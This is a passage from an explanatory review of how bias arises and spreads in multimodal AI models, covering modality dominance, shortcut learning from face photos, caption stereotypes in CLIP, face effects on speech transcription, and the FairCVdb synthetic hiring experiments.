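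These results carry over to nonlinear networks only in some settings. In a network with many more weights than its training data can determine, a long phase of learning from one channel can also become permanent, because the network may fit every label from that channel, partly by memorizing, before it has learned much from the second.

### Luck and overfitting

Chance can also decide which channel dominates, as Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022) proved in *Modality Competition* for a simple late-fusion network. The network classifies items, and each channel contains a characteristic pattern for each class. In a small share of cases, one channel's pattern is too faint to identify the class. Every neuron starts with random weights, so some neurons happen to match a pattern slightly better than others.

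Small leads then widen quickly. Early in training, a neuron's match with a pattern grows at a rate proportional to at least the square of its current size. If one match starts at 0.011 and another at 0.010, and each grows at a rate equal to its square, the second will have reached only 0.099 when the first reaches 1, so a 10 percent lead will have become a tenfold one.

Which channel dominates depends on the random initialization and on the strength of the pattern in each channel. The stronger channel is more likely to win, but Huang and colleagues show that the weaker one has a non-negligible chance of winning even when the difference in strength is extreme. The losing channel then stays near its starting level until training has almost finished. The network still makes no errors on its training data, so its training results don't show that it has failed to learn a channel. On new data,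 its error rate is approximately a weighted average of the rates that each channel would achieve alone, so it can't beat the best single channel.

The competition runs separately for each class, so one network may recognize some classes from images and others from text. Huang and colleagues saw signs of this when they trained a real network to classify items from pictures and text. The jointly trained image encoder had an accuracy of zero for classes such as "fabric" and "business", although a network trained on images alone had some success with them.

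They did not measure group gaps, but their result suggests that two training runs on the same applicants could produce differently biased models. One model might rely on the photo and the other on the résumé fields. In the earlier hiring example, that difference changed the gap more than sixfold. An employer could check for this by training the model from several random starts and comparing the gaps.

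Besides crowding out a channel, joint training can make a network less accurate than one trained on a single channel. Wang, Tran and Feiszli (2019), in *What Makes Training Multi-modal Classification Networks Hard?*, trained networks to recognize 400 human actions in about 240,000 video clips. A network that received only the pictures was right on 72.6 percent of new clips. Adding sound reduced accuracy to 71.4 percent, and adding both sound and optical flow (a record of movement between frames) reduced it to 70.0 percent. The larger networks could have matched the picture-only network by ignoring the extra inputs, so the drop came from how they were trained.

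Wang and colleagues blame overfitting, in which a network learns details of its training examples that don't hold for new ones. They measure it by dividing the growth in the gap between training error and validation error by the improvement in validation error. Suppose over the same period, training error falls by 0.5 in both a picture network and a sound network, while validation error falls by 0.4 for pictures and 0.1 for sound. The ratio is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25 for pictures and 0.4/0.1 = 4 for sound. The sound network is mostly memorizing while the picture network is still learning, so no single stopping point suits both. Early stopping did not solve the problem in their tests because it left the picture network undertrained.

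The sound did contain useful information. When Wang and colleagues rebalanced the channels during training, accuracy rose to 75.8 percent. So if a channel adds little to one trained model, or even harms it, that is weak evidence that the channel contains little useful information.

*A Closer Look at Multimodal Representation Collapse* (2025) traces the dominance of one channel to the layers that join the channels. A single neuron there can respond to features from several channels, and networks tend toward simple solutions with few independent patterns. Useful features from one channel can therefore become entangled with noise from another.

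The order of training may also matter. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) used closely matched sources, such as the two images from a stereo camera, so that neither was more informative than the other. Early training still had a lasting effect on how well the networks combined them. The analysis suggests that a model trained first on text, and only later on vision and sound, will miss synergistic information, which no single channel carries alone. In the earlier example of same-sex marriages, such a model might fail to connect the word "wife" with the gender of the face.

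### Protected attributes as a shortcut

Suppose past interviewers judged applicants partly on their qualifications and partly on their gender. Evidence of qualifications is scattered across dates, job titles and phrases, but a face usually reveals gender at once. The photo therefore gives a model a quick way to predict the part of the decisions that came from gender bias.

The larger the penalty, the more of the prediction can come from the photo. Suppose qualifications give the labels a standard deviation of 0.10, and interviewers scored women 0.10 lower than equally qualified men. With equal numbers of men and women, the penalty adds 0.05² = 0.0025 to the variance of the labels and qualifications add 0.10² = 0.01, so gender can explain at most a fifth of the variance. The résumé and biography encoders can still learn from the errors left by the other four fifths. The model will probably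 learn the penalty from a photo that reveals only gender, but the photo won't dominate the score unless the penalty is much larger or the qualifications are very hard to learn.

The shortcut could also mislead an auditor. The biography also reveals gender by mentioning the women's hockey team, and an encoder trained on biographies alone could learn to penalize that mention. In joint training, the model may learn the penalty from the photo first, so the biography encoder learns little of it. The biography branch would then look almost unbiased, and deleting the photo would appear to fix the system. But if the employer retrained the model without photos, the hockey team would become the best remaining predictor of the penalty.

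Guo, Nie and colleagues (2022) tested the general mechanism in *On Modality Bias Recognition and Reduction*, though not for social groups. They trained three networks to read handwritten digits whose colors were linked to their values. All three were about 99 percent accurate on new digits with the same color scheme, but accuracy fell to between 40 and 57 percent when the colors no longer went with the same digits. Many of the errors followed the old scheme. For example, the networks often read blue digits as 0, the most common blue digit in the training data.

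The digit test concerns two features more than two channels, because color and shape belong to the same image. A second test used separate inputs, a photograph and a written question about it. If "2" was the most common answer to "how many" questions in training, a model could do well by answering "2" and ignoring the photograph. Guo and colleagues ran three models on versions of the test in which the common answers differed between training and testing. The accuracy of the best model, LXMERT, fell from 73.1 to 51.8 percent on one pair of datasets.

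Accuracy fell much less in a third test, on videos of human actions. The shortcut there was the object in the frame, and changing which actions went with which objects lowered one network's accuracy only from 55.9 to 52.2 percent. Guo and colleagues suggest that the drop was small because the most common object was a person, who could be performing almost any action.

These experiments show that networks can come to depend on an easily read feature that predicts the labels. Extending this result to gender or race is an inference. It is a reasonable one, because the mechanism does not require the feature to be a color or a type of question. But the effect was weak in the videos, so a penalty in past decisions may not make the photo dominant in every case.

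### Dominance in current models

The theories above describe networks that learn their channels together from scratch. Large multimodal language models usually start from separately trained encoders and language models, so researchers mostly study their behavior by changing the inputs and comparing the answers.

In *Physics-based phenomenological characterization of cross-modal bias in multimodal models*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) compared how models recognize emotions from faces, voices and both together. They asked two models, Qwen2.5-Omni and Gemma 3n, to label 7,442 clips of 91 actors with one of six emotions. The models received the face and voice together, the face with a silent soundtrack, or the voice with blank frames. In both models, the errors on the combined clips resembled the errors on faces alone much more than those on voices alone.

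Kim and colleagues also barred the models from choosing certain emotions, up to four of the six at a time. The wrong answers were spread unevenly over the remaining options. With the face present, Qwen2.5-Omni favored "neutral", or "happy" when "neutral" was unavailable. Gemma 3n had a very strong tendency to answer "neutral" when it received only the voice, but adding the face almost eliminated this tendency.

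Kim and colleagues conclude that adding inputs can reinforce the dominance of one channel. Their evidence supports a narrower claim, that adding the voice did little to change the errors the models made from the face. They use diagrams to show that the errors with and without the voice are similar, but give no statistic for how similar. Faces may also be more informative than voices in these clips, which would make relying on them sensible. The Gemma result shows that dominance can help, since the face suppressed a strong bias in the voice channel. The study, a position paper, did not compare social groups, so it does not establish whether a bias against women or speakers with an accent would behave the same way.

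The paper also includes a simulation in which two groups of 50 oscillators represent two channels. With weak attention (the mechanism that lets parts of a transformer draw on one another), one channel dominated and predictions were poor. Predictions were best with strong attention, when both channels contributed equally. The simulation illustrates a possible cause but did not involve a trained language model.

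In another test, models mostly followed a written word rather than the picture beneath it. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, showed seven models a simple line drawing of a cat with the word "DOG" printed over it and asked them to name the animal they saw. Six of the models, including GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered "dog" in all 50 trials, in both English and Chinese. Grok 4 Fast answered "cat" 12 times out of 50 in English and never in Chinese.

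The word was part of the image and the written prompt did not mention a dog, so both clues came through the visual channel. The result therefore does not prove that text dominates images. The 50 trials repeated one drawing, so they show how consistently the models responded to that drawing, not how they respond to labelled pictures in general. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, and Zheng and colleagues note that a more realistic cat might have changed some of the answers.

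Elsewhere in the same study, the image overrode the written prompt. One picture showed four buttons and the words "Please be sure to select B", while the prompt asked for a random choice. Most models chose B in the majority of trials. Another picture showed four identical roses, except that one had a blur too faint for people to notice casually. When asked in English to choose at random, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the blurred rose 44 times out of 50.

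*Tri-PvP* separates these effects better because it varies the form of the evidence and the channel independently. For each question, the image, the sound and the text point to three different answers. The image may be a photograph of a cat or a picture of the sentence "A cat is involved here", and the sound may be a recording of meowing or a voice speaking such a sentence. The benchmark contains 8,000 of these conflicts and uses the same sets of conflicting answers in all four combinations of form.

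Across five models and four combinations of image and sound, the answer from the image was the most common outcome in 18 of 20 cases. Both exceptions involved Qwen2.5-Omni and images of sentences. Images had much more influence as photographs than as written sentences. When the sound was a spoken sentence, Qwen2.5-Omni followed the image 49.7 percent of the time if it was a photograph, but only 12.7 percent if it was a written sentence. Sound, in contrast, had more influence when it was speech. When the image was a photograph, Gemma 4 followed the sound 25.4 percent of the time if it was speech, but only 0.9 percent if it was a natural recording.

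*Tri-PvP* plausibly suggests that each channel has the most influence when it carries the kind of signal its encoder learned to extract. Developers generally train image encoders to capture what a picture shows, and often train audio encoders to transcribe speech. The benchmark did not test this explanation by retraining the encoders, but it found that a simple classifier could predict from a model's internal activity which channel the answer would follow, before the model produced a word.

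Models do not rely more on images in every task. Kim and colleagues cite work in which models that received chest X-rays with clinical notes relied mainly on the notes. A channel that dominates in one format also may not dominate in another. If an employer tests a model with typed biographies and then uploads scanned ones, the model receives the biographies as images instead of text, and the photo may affect the result more or less than it did in the test.

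## Can bias in one channel change how another is read?

A biased channel can affect a score indirectly, by changing what a model extracts from another channel. During training, stereotypes in captions can influence how the model later encodes photographs without text. The effect can also occur when the model is in use. For example, a speech recognizer that receives both video and sound may transcribe the same recording differently when the face on screen changes.

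### How captions shape the encoding of photos

The image–text model CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text. Both map their inputs to points on the same sphere (*Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, 2026). The similarity s of a photo and a caption is the cosine of the angle between their points. It is 1 if the points coincide and 0 if they are at right angles.

CLIP's training objective, which Uesaka, Suzuki and colleagues (2024) write out in *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric*, is a matching task. The model receives a batch of photos and captions and has to work out which belong together. For a photo x with caption y, it calculates the probability of the correct match as

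p = exp(s(x, y)/τ) / Σₖ exp(s(x, yₖ)/τ)

where the sum runs over all the captions in the batch. The temperature τ is a number, adjusted during training, that sets how much small differences in similarity matter. The penalty is −ln p, averaged over all photos and then averaged with the reverse task, in which each caption has to find its photo.

If a photo has a similarity of 0.30 with its own caption and 0.28 and 0.25 with two other captions, and τ is 0.01, then p is 0.88 and the penalty is 0.13. Training reduces the penalty by moving the photo toward its own caption and away from the other two.

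The objective rewards any regularity that helps with matching, including a stereotype. Uesaka and colleagues restate a known result that the penalty is lowest when, for every photo and caption,

s(x, y)/τ = ln[p(x, y) / (p(x)p(y))] + a constant

The logarithm is the pointwise mutual information of the pair. It is zero if the photo and caption occur together as often as they would by chance, and positive if they occur together more often.

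In the earlier example of engineers, suppose that photos differ only in whether they show a man or a woman, that there are equal numbers of each, and that 80 percent of the photos captioned "engineer" show men. The logarithm is then ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 for men and ln(0.2/0.5) = −0.92 for women. The difference is 1.39, so at a temperature of 0.01 a man's photo is 0.014 more similar to "engineer" than a woman's. This difference is small on a scale that runs up to 1, but it is enough that a model choosing which of the two photos matches "engineer" gives the man's photo a probability of 80 percent, the same as men's share of the photos with that caption.

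The stereotype now affects the encoding of photos. Even if an employer deleted every biography, the image encoder would still place photos of women farther from "engineer". Real photos contain much more than gender, so a photo of a woman beside a bridge plan may be closer to the word than one of a man on a beach. Uesaka and colleagues also note that a trained model may not reach the ideal similarities, because training can stop at a different solution and embeddings of limited length cannot represent every pattern of pairings.

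Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, measured how closely gender associations in CLIP models match those in their training data. LAION-400M contains about 400 million captioned images from the web and has been used to train several CLIP models. Girrbach and colleagues used automated classifiers to label the perceived gender of about 200 million people in the images. For each of 2,261 social categories, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", they calculated how often the word accompanied images of women rather than men. They then measured how much closer a CLIP model placed the word to photos of women than to photos of men.

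A straight line through the results explained 57 to 71 percent of the variation in the model's gender bias, depending on which photos Girrbach and colleagues used for the test. A straight line is only an approximation, because the gender difference in the formula above depends on the logarithm of the ratio of women to men, but curved fits explained just one to three percentage points more. The researchers suggest that indirect links account for some of the rest, as when a word seldom appears beside women but often appears beside another word that is common beside women.

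The same captions also associated some groups with crime. Among images whose captions included crime-related words, the share showing men was 57 percent above its usual level. The share showing people the classifier labelled Black was 51 percent above its usual level, and the share showing people it labelled Middle Eastern was 206 percent above, or about triple. There were too few pairings to determine whether the racial associations carried over to the models as the gender ones did.

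Girrbach and colleagues did not retrain CLIP on rebalanced captions, so this evidence is correlational. Their gender classifier was built on a model related to CLIP and could have made the same errors, but two people checked 648 images and found no case in which it confused men with women.

### Early tests with words and pictures

CLIP encodes images and text separately. Another family of models, developed around 2019, processes them together, so the embedding of a word can depend on the picture beside it. Researchers hoped that pictures would correct stereotypes learned from text, for example by showing that a particular doctor is a woman.

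Ross, Katz and Barbu (2020), in *Measuring Social Biases in Grounded Vision and Language Embeddings*, tested this hope on two such models, ViLBERT and VisualBERT. They adapted the Word Embedding Association Test, which measures whether a word w is closer to one set of words, A, than to another, B:

s(w, A, B) = average cosine of w with A − average cosine of w with B

If A contains "lawyer" and B contains "teacher", the test takes the difference between the average s for words meaning "man" and the average for words meaning "woman", and divides it by the standard deviation. The result, called an effect size, works like the standardized gap d. The adapted version pairs each word with an image from a set of 10,228.

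Averaged over all the images, the biases were at least as large as those in text-only models. The text-only figures came from an earlier study of different models with different training data, so this comparison does not show that images increased the biases.

Ross and colleagues then matched the images to the group being tested. For "woman" they used only pictures of women, including women lawyers and women teachers, and for "man" only pictures of men. If the models had relied on the pictures, the bias should have disappeared. The researchers concluded that the bias was largely unaffected, and that language contributed far more to it than vision.

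In a later version of the paper, Ross, Katz and Barbu tested two more models and reported more mixed results. When they measured words within a sentence, ViLBERT's effect size for gender and occupation was 1.53 with all images and 1.46 with matched ones. When they measured single words as captions, it was 0.86 with all images and 0.05 with matched ones. They still found that stereotypes tended to outweigh visual evidence, but now attributed the bias to both channels, with language dominant only in some models. The *Survey of Social Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2023) cites later research that found the association test behind these effect sizes unsuitable for models of this kind.

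Srinivasan and Bisk (2021), in *Worst of Both Worlds*, used the models' predictions instead of distances. They gave a model called VL-BERT a photo and a caption with a missing word, such as "The man is carrying a ___", and recorded the probability of the correct object. To isolate the effect of the caption, they calculated

ln[P(purse | "man", photo) / P(purse | "person", photo)]

and did the same for "woman". To isolate the effect of the photo, they kept "person" in the caption and compared photos of men with photos of women. They used six objects (apron, suit, briefcase, purse, wine and beer), with six photos of men and six of women for each.

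Srinivasan and Bisk found that VL-BERT gave "purse" a higher probability when the caption mentioned a woman, and also when the photo showed one. The model sometimes gave a stereotyped object a higher probability than the object in the picture. The researchers write that this happened often, but they give examples rather than a rate.

The paper's subtitle is "Biases Compound in Pre-trained Vision-and-Language Models". In the strict sense, compounding requires a combined gap larger than either channel's gap, which here would be

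ln[P(purse | "woman", photo of a woman) / P(purse | "man", photo of a man)]

Srinivasan and Bisk had the photos and captions to calculate the combined effect, but they report only the effects of changing one channel at a time. If the word "woman" and a photo of a woman each double the probability of "purse", and the two effects are independent, then the biases compound and together quadruple it. But the photo may add little when the caption has already stated the person's gender.

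The paper also compares VL-BERT with BERT, a text-only model, on 40 stereotyped objects. VL-BERT associated most of the objects more strongly with men than BERT did. However, this compares two models with different training, not two channels of one model. The shift toward men also strengthens the stereotype linking men with briefcases but weakens the one linking women with cats. The paper shows that both channels carry gender bias, but leaves open whether the biases compound.

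### From embeddings to search results

Bias in an embedding matters to people only if it affects what a system does. In *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025) studied searches that use embeddings directly, without further training. They tested BLIP-2 and two sizes of CLIP.

In one experiment, researchers took 1,000 standardized face photos for each of six groups, such as Black women and White men. For each photo, they measured how much closer its embedding was to 25 very positive sentences than to 25 very negative ones. They also retrieved the 500 sentences closest to the photo and averaged people's ratings of how positive the key words in those sentences were. They then calculated the rank correlation between the two measures, which is 1 if both put the photos in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Other experiments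 searched for images using text, or retrieved members of social groups instead of positive and negative content. The average correlation was 0.83 over 114 analyses.

A high correlation was likely, because both measures depend on the same similarities. A photo that lies close to negative sentences will also retrieve negative sentences. Also, 42 of the 114 analyses were baseline checks, such as whether pleasant images retrieve pleasant words. Ghate and colleagues reply that the result is not trivial, because the correlation varied by group. For example, when BLIP-2 searched for images using group names, the correlation was 0.86 for White women and 0.51 for Asian men.

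The correlation also does not measure the gap between groups. Each analysis covers one group, so the correlation would stay the same if every photo of a Black woman retrieved sentences that were more negative by the same amount. The separate measurements of the embeddings are more informative about that gap. On a standardized scale, the association with positive content was −1.43 for Black women, −1.31 for Black men, about 0.45 for White men and women, and 1.21 for Asian women. Together, the two results suggest that an off-the-shelf search with these models would return more negative text for photos of Black people.

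The finding applies less clearly to a model that an employer trains further on its own hiring records. Ghate and colleagues cite earlier studies in which biases in embeddings were weakly or inconsistently related to biases in the final task after further training.

### Larger models and misleading context

In several of these tests, the correlation was higher for the larger CLIP model than for the smaller one, so Ghate and colleagues warn that bias may carry over more strongly as models grow. Two sizes of one model are little evidence for a trend. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) compared 194 public CLIP-type models with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters.

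Sarridis and colleagues used three tests, the first of which, ImageNet, measures general accuracy at recognizing objects. In CelebA, the model must tell whether a celebrity has blond hair, and gender is a misleading cue because few of the blond people are men. In UrbanCars, the model must tell whether a car is a city or a country type, and both the background and a nearby object can mislead it, as when a pickup truck stands on a city street beside a traffic light. For CelebA and UrbanCars, they report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of label and cues that the model handles worst. In CelebA, that group is usually blond men.

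| Test | Rank correlation with model size | Rank correlation with amount of training data | Average change when only model size increases |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.68 | 0.59 | +2.6 points |
| CelebA, worst group | 0.48 | 0.57 | −0.6 points |
| UrbanCars, worst group | 0.05 | 0.41 | −4.2 points |

The last column is the most useful because it compares models that share a design and training data. Larger models did better on ImageNet in 25 of 26 comparisons, but on UrbanCars they did better in 12 and worse in 13. This is evidence that size doesn't reliably help, but only weak evidence that it does harm.

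A breakdown of the UrbanCars results suggests that this is because larger models make better use of context, which helps only when the context is typical. The correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52 for cars in their expected setting and 0.16 when both cues were misleading. By analogy, a larger model might become better at recognizing engineers who look like the engineers in its training captions, but improve much less on other engineers.

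Sarridis and colleagues recommend paying attention to the quality of training data. On UrbanCars, models trained on one curated dataset averaged 78.7 percent, while models trained on an unfiltered dataset of similar size averaged 54.1 percent. They attribute this gap to curation alone, but the averages cover models of different designs. Among models trained on about a billion pairs from the same source, those using filtered data and those using unfiltered data both averaged 62.0 percent on UrbanCars. On CelebA, however, the filtered-data models averaged 81.1 percent and the unfiltered-data models 52.7 percent.

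Only CelebA involves a social group, and its hair color task is very different from hiring. The tests also differ in more than the number of misleading cues, since the UrbanCars images are composites of separate cars, objects and backgrounds. Those differences may partly explain the fall in correlation from 0.48 to 0.05. The study covered no proprietary models and none above 3.6 billion parameters, so it does not show how the largest current systems behave.

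### The same voice with different faces

The studies above compare different photos, words or models, so it is hard to isolate the effect of one channel on another. *You Have a Face for Radio* (Nachesa, Niculae and Gautam, 2026) came much closer to isolating this effect by keeping the sound constant and changing the face.

The researchers selected 500 face photos, 50 for each combination of two genders and five ethnicities (Asian, Black, Indian, Latino and White). They paired every face with each of 150 recordings of English speech, 50 each from people with Indian, US and UK accents. Software animated the mouths to match the words, which produced 75,000 videos. Two models then transcribed the videos, with and without background chatter. mWhisper-Flamingo is a specialist system that receives the sound and a grayscale crop of the mouth, while Gemini 2.5 Flash is a general-purpose model that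 receives the whole video.

The measure was word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. Because every face appeared with every recording, any systematic difference between groups of faces must come from the video. The table shows the largest difference, in percentage points, between any two combinations of gender and ethnicity.

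| Model | Accent | Clean audio | Noisy audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| mWhisper-Flamingo | Indian | 4.05* | 1.71 |
| mWhisper-Flamingo | US | 0.98 | 3.95* |
| mWhisper-Flamingo | UK | 2.27* | 2.84* |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Indian | 1.19* | 2.73* |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | US | 0.26 | 0.95* |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | UK | 0.90 | 1.62* |

When many differences are compared, the largest will look impressive by chance alone, so Nachesa and colleagues shuffled the face labels 10,000 times within each recording and compared the real differences with the largest ones in the shuffled data. Asterisks mark results with a p-value below 0.005 after further correction.

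The largest gap, 4.05 points, is between Indian men's faces and Asian men's faces paired with the same Indian-accented recordings. That is about 40 more errors in a 1,000-word interview, and these errors would carry into any later step that uses the transcript. An employer who scores only the text, believing that appearance can't matter, could still be using a transcript that depends on the applicant's face.

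Noise widened the largest difference in five of the six rows, possibly because the models rely more on the video when the sound is poor. With clean audio, adding video increased the average error rate for every accent and both models. With noisy audio, adding video reduced Gemini's error rate by about four points for Indian and US accents but made no difference for UK accents. It reduced mWhisper-Flamingo's error rate only for UK accents.

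### Do voice and face disadvantages add up?

The full results allow a rough test of whether the two disadvantages simply add together. In the next table, the accent penalty is how much higher the error rate is for Indian-accented recordings than for US-accented ones when both are shown with White faces. The face penalty is how much higher the error rate is for Indian faces than for White faces. If the penalties simply add, the face penalty should be the same for both accents.

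| Model and audio | Accent penalty | Face penalty, US accent | Face penalty, Indian accent |
|---|---|---|---|
| mWhisper-Flamingo, clean | 10.78 | 0.16 | 1.06 |
| mWhisper-Flamingo, noisy | 24.26 | 1.45 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, clean | 2.04 | 0.13 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, noisy | 14.96 | 0.35 | 1.38 |

Error rates were higher with Indian faces than with White faces in every row, for both Indian and UK accents. In three of the four rows, the face penalty was larger for Indian-accented speech, so the combined penalty exceeded the sum of the separate face and accent penalties. In the fourth it was smaller, perhaps because the model already made so many errors that the face could add few more. Nachesa and colleagues did not test this interaction, and the differences are only about one point, so they could be due to chance. The safer conclusion is that the face penalty adds to a much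 larger accent penalty.

Adding video also increased Gemini's accent penalty. With clean audio and no video, its error rate was 0.57 points higher for Indian than for US accents. The gap grew to 2.04 points when both accents were paired with White faces, and to 2.81 points when Indian-accented speech was paired with Indian faces and US-accented speech with White faces. This fits the definition of compounding, but most of the increase was already present when all the faces were White.

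The accent figures are weaker evidence than the face figures because the three sets of recordings contain different speakers and sentences, and may differ in sound quality. There are also only 50 recordings per accent, so the margins of error for the sound-only results are several points wide.

### Limits of the face-swap test

Nachesa and colleagues interpret their results as a machine version of reverse linguistic stereotyping, in which people understand the same speech less well, or rate it as less intelligible, when they believe the speaker belongs to another ethnic group. Studies have found this in listeners who heard identical English recordings with photos of White or Asian faces. In one small study, the effect seemed to disappear when listeners watched videos.

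The experiment shows that the face affects the transcript, but it does not show that a stereotype is responsible. The animation software may draw some mouths less accurately than others, for example because of facial hair or lighting, which would give the recognizer worse visual information for those faces. This explanation is especially plausible for mWhisper-Flamingo, which receives only the area around the mouth. Nachesa and colleagues inspected some of the videos by hand, but acknowledge that the software can produce unrealistic or mistimed movements.

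They also repeated the test with still photos and again found differences between groups, so they conclude that the bias does not come from the animation. But the pattern of differences changed. With clean, Indian-accented speech, mWhisper-Flamingo's error rate was highest for Indian faces when the lips moved but lowest for Indian faces in still photos. The test therefore shows that the models respond to faces even without animation, but the animation may still have affected which groups fared worst.

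Rare failures can also distort the average error rates. Gemini sometimes invented a long passage or described the background noise at length instead of transcribing the speech, and one such output can contain more errors than the recording has words. In the test with still photos, noise and UK accents, Gemini's error rates for Asian women's and Asian men's faces differed by 63 points. A few of these outputs are a more likely cause than a consistent difference in how well it recognized the speech.

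Both models date from 2025, and Google has since released newer versions of Gemini. The gaps may differ in size for current systems or real video. Researchers could rerun the lip-synced test on any model that accepts video, but they would need recordings of real people speaking the same sentences to tell whether a gap comes from a stereotype or from poorly rendered mouth movements.

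## What happens when résumé fields, a biography and a face photo are scored together?

In real hiring records, nobody knows how much of the gap between two groups' scores is bias. Researchers can avoid this problem by inventing applicants, giving each one a fair score, and then lowering the scores of one group by a known amount. FairCVdb, the collection of synthetic profiles used in the hiring experiment described earlier, follows this approach. Its creators at the Universidad Autónoma de Madrid also designed FairCVtest, a set of experiments on FairCVdb to test how a trained model picks up the bias.

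### Profiles with a planted penalty

Peña, Serna and colleagues (2020) built the first version in *Bias in Multimodal AI*. Each of its 24,000 profiles has a gender, an ethnic group, a photo and 12 résumé fields, which cover education, availability, experience, a recommendation letter and eight languages. The photos show 24,000 real people, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and White men and women.

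Peña, Serna and colleagues (2023) presented the second version in *Human-Centric Multimodal Machine Learning*. They cut the languages to three, which left seven fields, and added a name and a short biography. The biographies are real ones from the web and describe people in ten occupations, such as journalist, surgeon and teacher. They matched each biography to a profile by gender only, so the photo and the biography in a profile belong to different people.

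In this design, a model can learn gender and ethnicity from the photo, but nothing about qualifications. It can learn gender and occupation from the biography, which has no systematic link to the profile's ethnic group. The résumé fields are supposed to reveal neither gender nor ethnicity.

The neutral score is a weighted sum:

T = α₁x₁ + … + α₇x₇ + αₛS + β

Here x₁ to x₇ are the résumé fields, on a scale from 0 to 1, and S measures how well the applicant's professional sector suits the job. Peña and colleagues set the weights α after consulting a recruitment expert. The last term, β, is a small random number, so two applicants with identical qualifications can get slightly different scores. Gender and ethnicity do not appear in the formula, so the groups have nearly the same distribution of scores.

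The researchers then made two biased copies of the scores. In one, they lowered the scores of women. In the other, they lowered the scores of one ethnic group, raised those of another by the same amount and left the third unchanged. In the first version of the data, the gap between men and women was 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and each ethnic group was 0.15 from the next, which put the highest and lowest 0.3 apart (Ortega, Fierrez and colleagues, 2020, *Symbolic AI for XAI*).

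The dataset also links two résumé fields, one of them a language skill, to gender. Ortega and colleagues used a method that turns a trained model into readable rules, and noticed that these fields mattered more when the scores were biased by gender. The dataset's creators confirmed that they had added this random link to imitate real social patterns.

### What the networks learned from each channel

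In the 2020 experiments, Peña and colleagues trained small networks on 19,200 profiles and used them to score the other 4,800. The table shows who made the top 100.

| Labels | Inputs besides the résumé fields | Men / women | Ethnic groups 1 / 2 / 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Stated gender and ethnicity | 51 / 49 | 33 / 34 / 33 |
| Biased | Stated gender and ethnicity | 87 / 13 | 90 / 9 / 1 |
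| Biased | None | 50 / 50 | 32 / 34 / 34 |
| Biased | Photo | 77 / 23 | 53 / 31 / 16 |
| Biased | Photo features with gender and ethnicity removed | 50 / 50 | 35 / 30 / 35 |

The labels penalized women, but the network in the third row could not infer gender from its inputs, so it could not reproduce the penalty. Its results were fairer, but it had the highest error of the first four networks because it could not predict the part of the labels that depended on gender.

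Adding the photo brought the bias back. The face encoder was trained only to recognize individuals, and the researchers compressed its output from 2,048 numbers to 20, but those 20 still contained enough information about gender and ethnicity to bias the scores. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between men's and women's scores was 0.171, compared with 0.452 when the network received gender directly.

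The 2023 network encoded the photo and the biography separately, then combined them with the résumé fields in a shared network. With neutral labels, men made up 51.9 percent of the top 1,000 and the divergence was 0.019. With gender-biased labels, men made up 72.9 percent, an adverse impact ratio of 0.37, and the divergence was 0.320. With ethnicity-biased labels, the three ethnic groups had 50.8, 30.4 and 18.8 percent of the top 1,000 places.

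Peña and colleagues then trained separate classifiers to predict gender from the first layer after the channels joined. The best classifier was 65.0 percent accurate on the network trained with neutral labels and 89.5 percent accurate on the one trained with gender-biased labels. Both networks received the same photos and biographies, so the difference comes from the labels. A network trained to predict a gender penalty learns to extract gender. The 65.0 percent figure also shows that a network can carry some information about gender while scoring men and women nearly equally.

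The photo may add little to the gender bias once the model has a biography. In *Addressing Bias in LLMs*, Peña, Fierrez and colleagues (2025) trained models on the fields and biographies alone, using two language models to encode the text. With gender-biased labels, the divergences were 0.310 and 0.339, close to the 0.320 for the network that also received photos. The comparison is rough because the networks differ in other ways, but it suggests that removing the photo and keeping the biography would leave most of the gender bias.

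### Removing gender and ethnicity from the inputs

The last row of the table comes from a method called SensitiveNets, which changes the photo features so that they no longer reveal a protected attribute. A detector estimates the probability P that a face belongs to a man. Training then adds a penalty to the usual error:

Δ = log(1 + |0.9 − P|)

The penalty is zero only if P is 0.9, whether the person is a man or a woman. To avoid it, the encoder has to produce features that the detector scores as equally male for everyone, while keeping the information needed to tell individuals apart.

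With these features, the top 100 went from 77 men and 23 women to 50 of each. That is a small sample, and a random draw from equal groups would give a split of 55 to 45 or more uneven over a third of the time. The divergence across all 4,800 profiles is better evidence, and it fell to about the level of the networks without bias.

In 2023, Peña and colleagues combined this method with "blinded" biographies, which leave out names, pronouns and other explicit signs of gender. Men then made up 52.8 percent of the top 1,000. The three ethnic groups made up 36.7, 32.7 and 30.6 percent, and the average divergence between them fell from 0.178 to 0.061.

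The method prevents the network from inferring who received the penalty, so the network should fit the biased labels less well, as in 2020. It does not identify or correct unfair labels. The 2023 paper also claims a worse fit, but it reports a lower loss after the removal (0.035) than before (0.49). The 0.49 is probably a misprint, since an average error that large on a scale from 0 to 1 would be worse than giving everyone the same middling score.

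Classifiers could still identify the ethnic group from the fused features about 49 percent of the time, against 33 percent by chance. Peña and colleagues attribute this to the résumé fields, which they call a "soft proxy" for ethnicity. That is hard to reconcile with Ortega and colleagues' statement that the creators generated the qualifications independently of gender and ethnicity. If the fields are independent, the remaining information about ethnicity must come from photo features that SensitiveNets did not fully clean. Training a classifier on the fields alone would show whether they contain information about ethnicity.

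Blinding the biographies also left clues to gender. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys, 2026) trained networks to predict gender from the résumé fields and biographies, using nine text encoders. Accuracy was 97 percent or more with the original biographies and between 75 and 80 percent with the blinded ones. The corresponding figure for the 2023 scoring network was only 54 percent, but that classifier could use only the information the scoring network had kept. A scoring network with a stronger text encoder might keep more of the clues and bring back part of the penalty.

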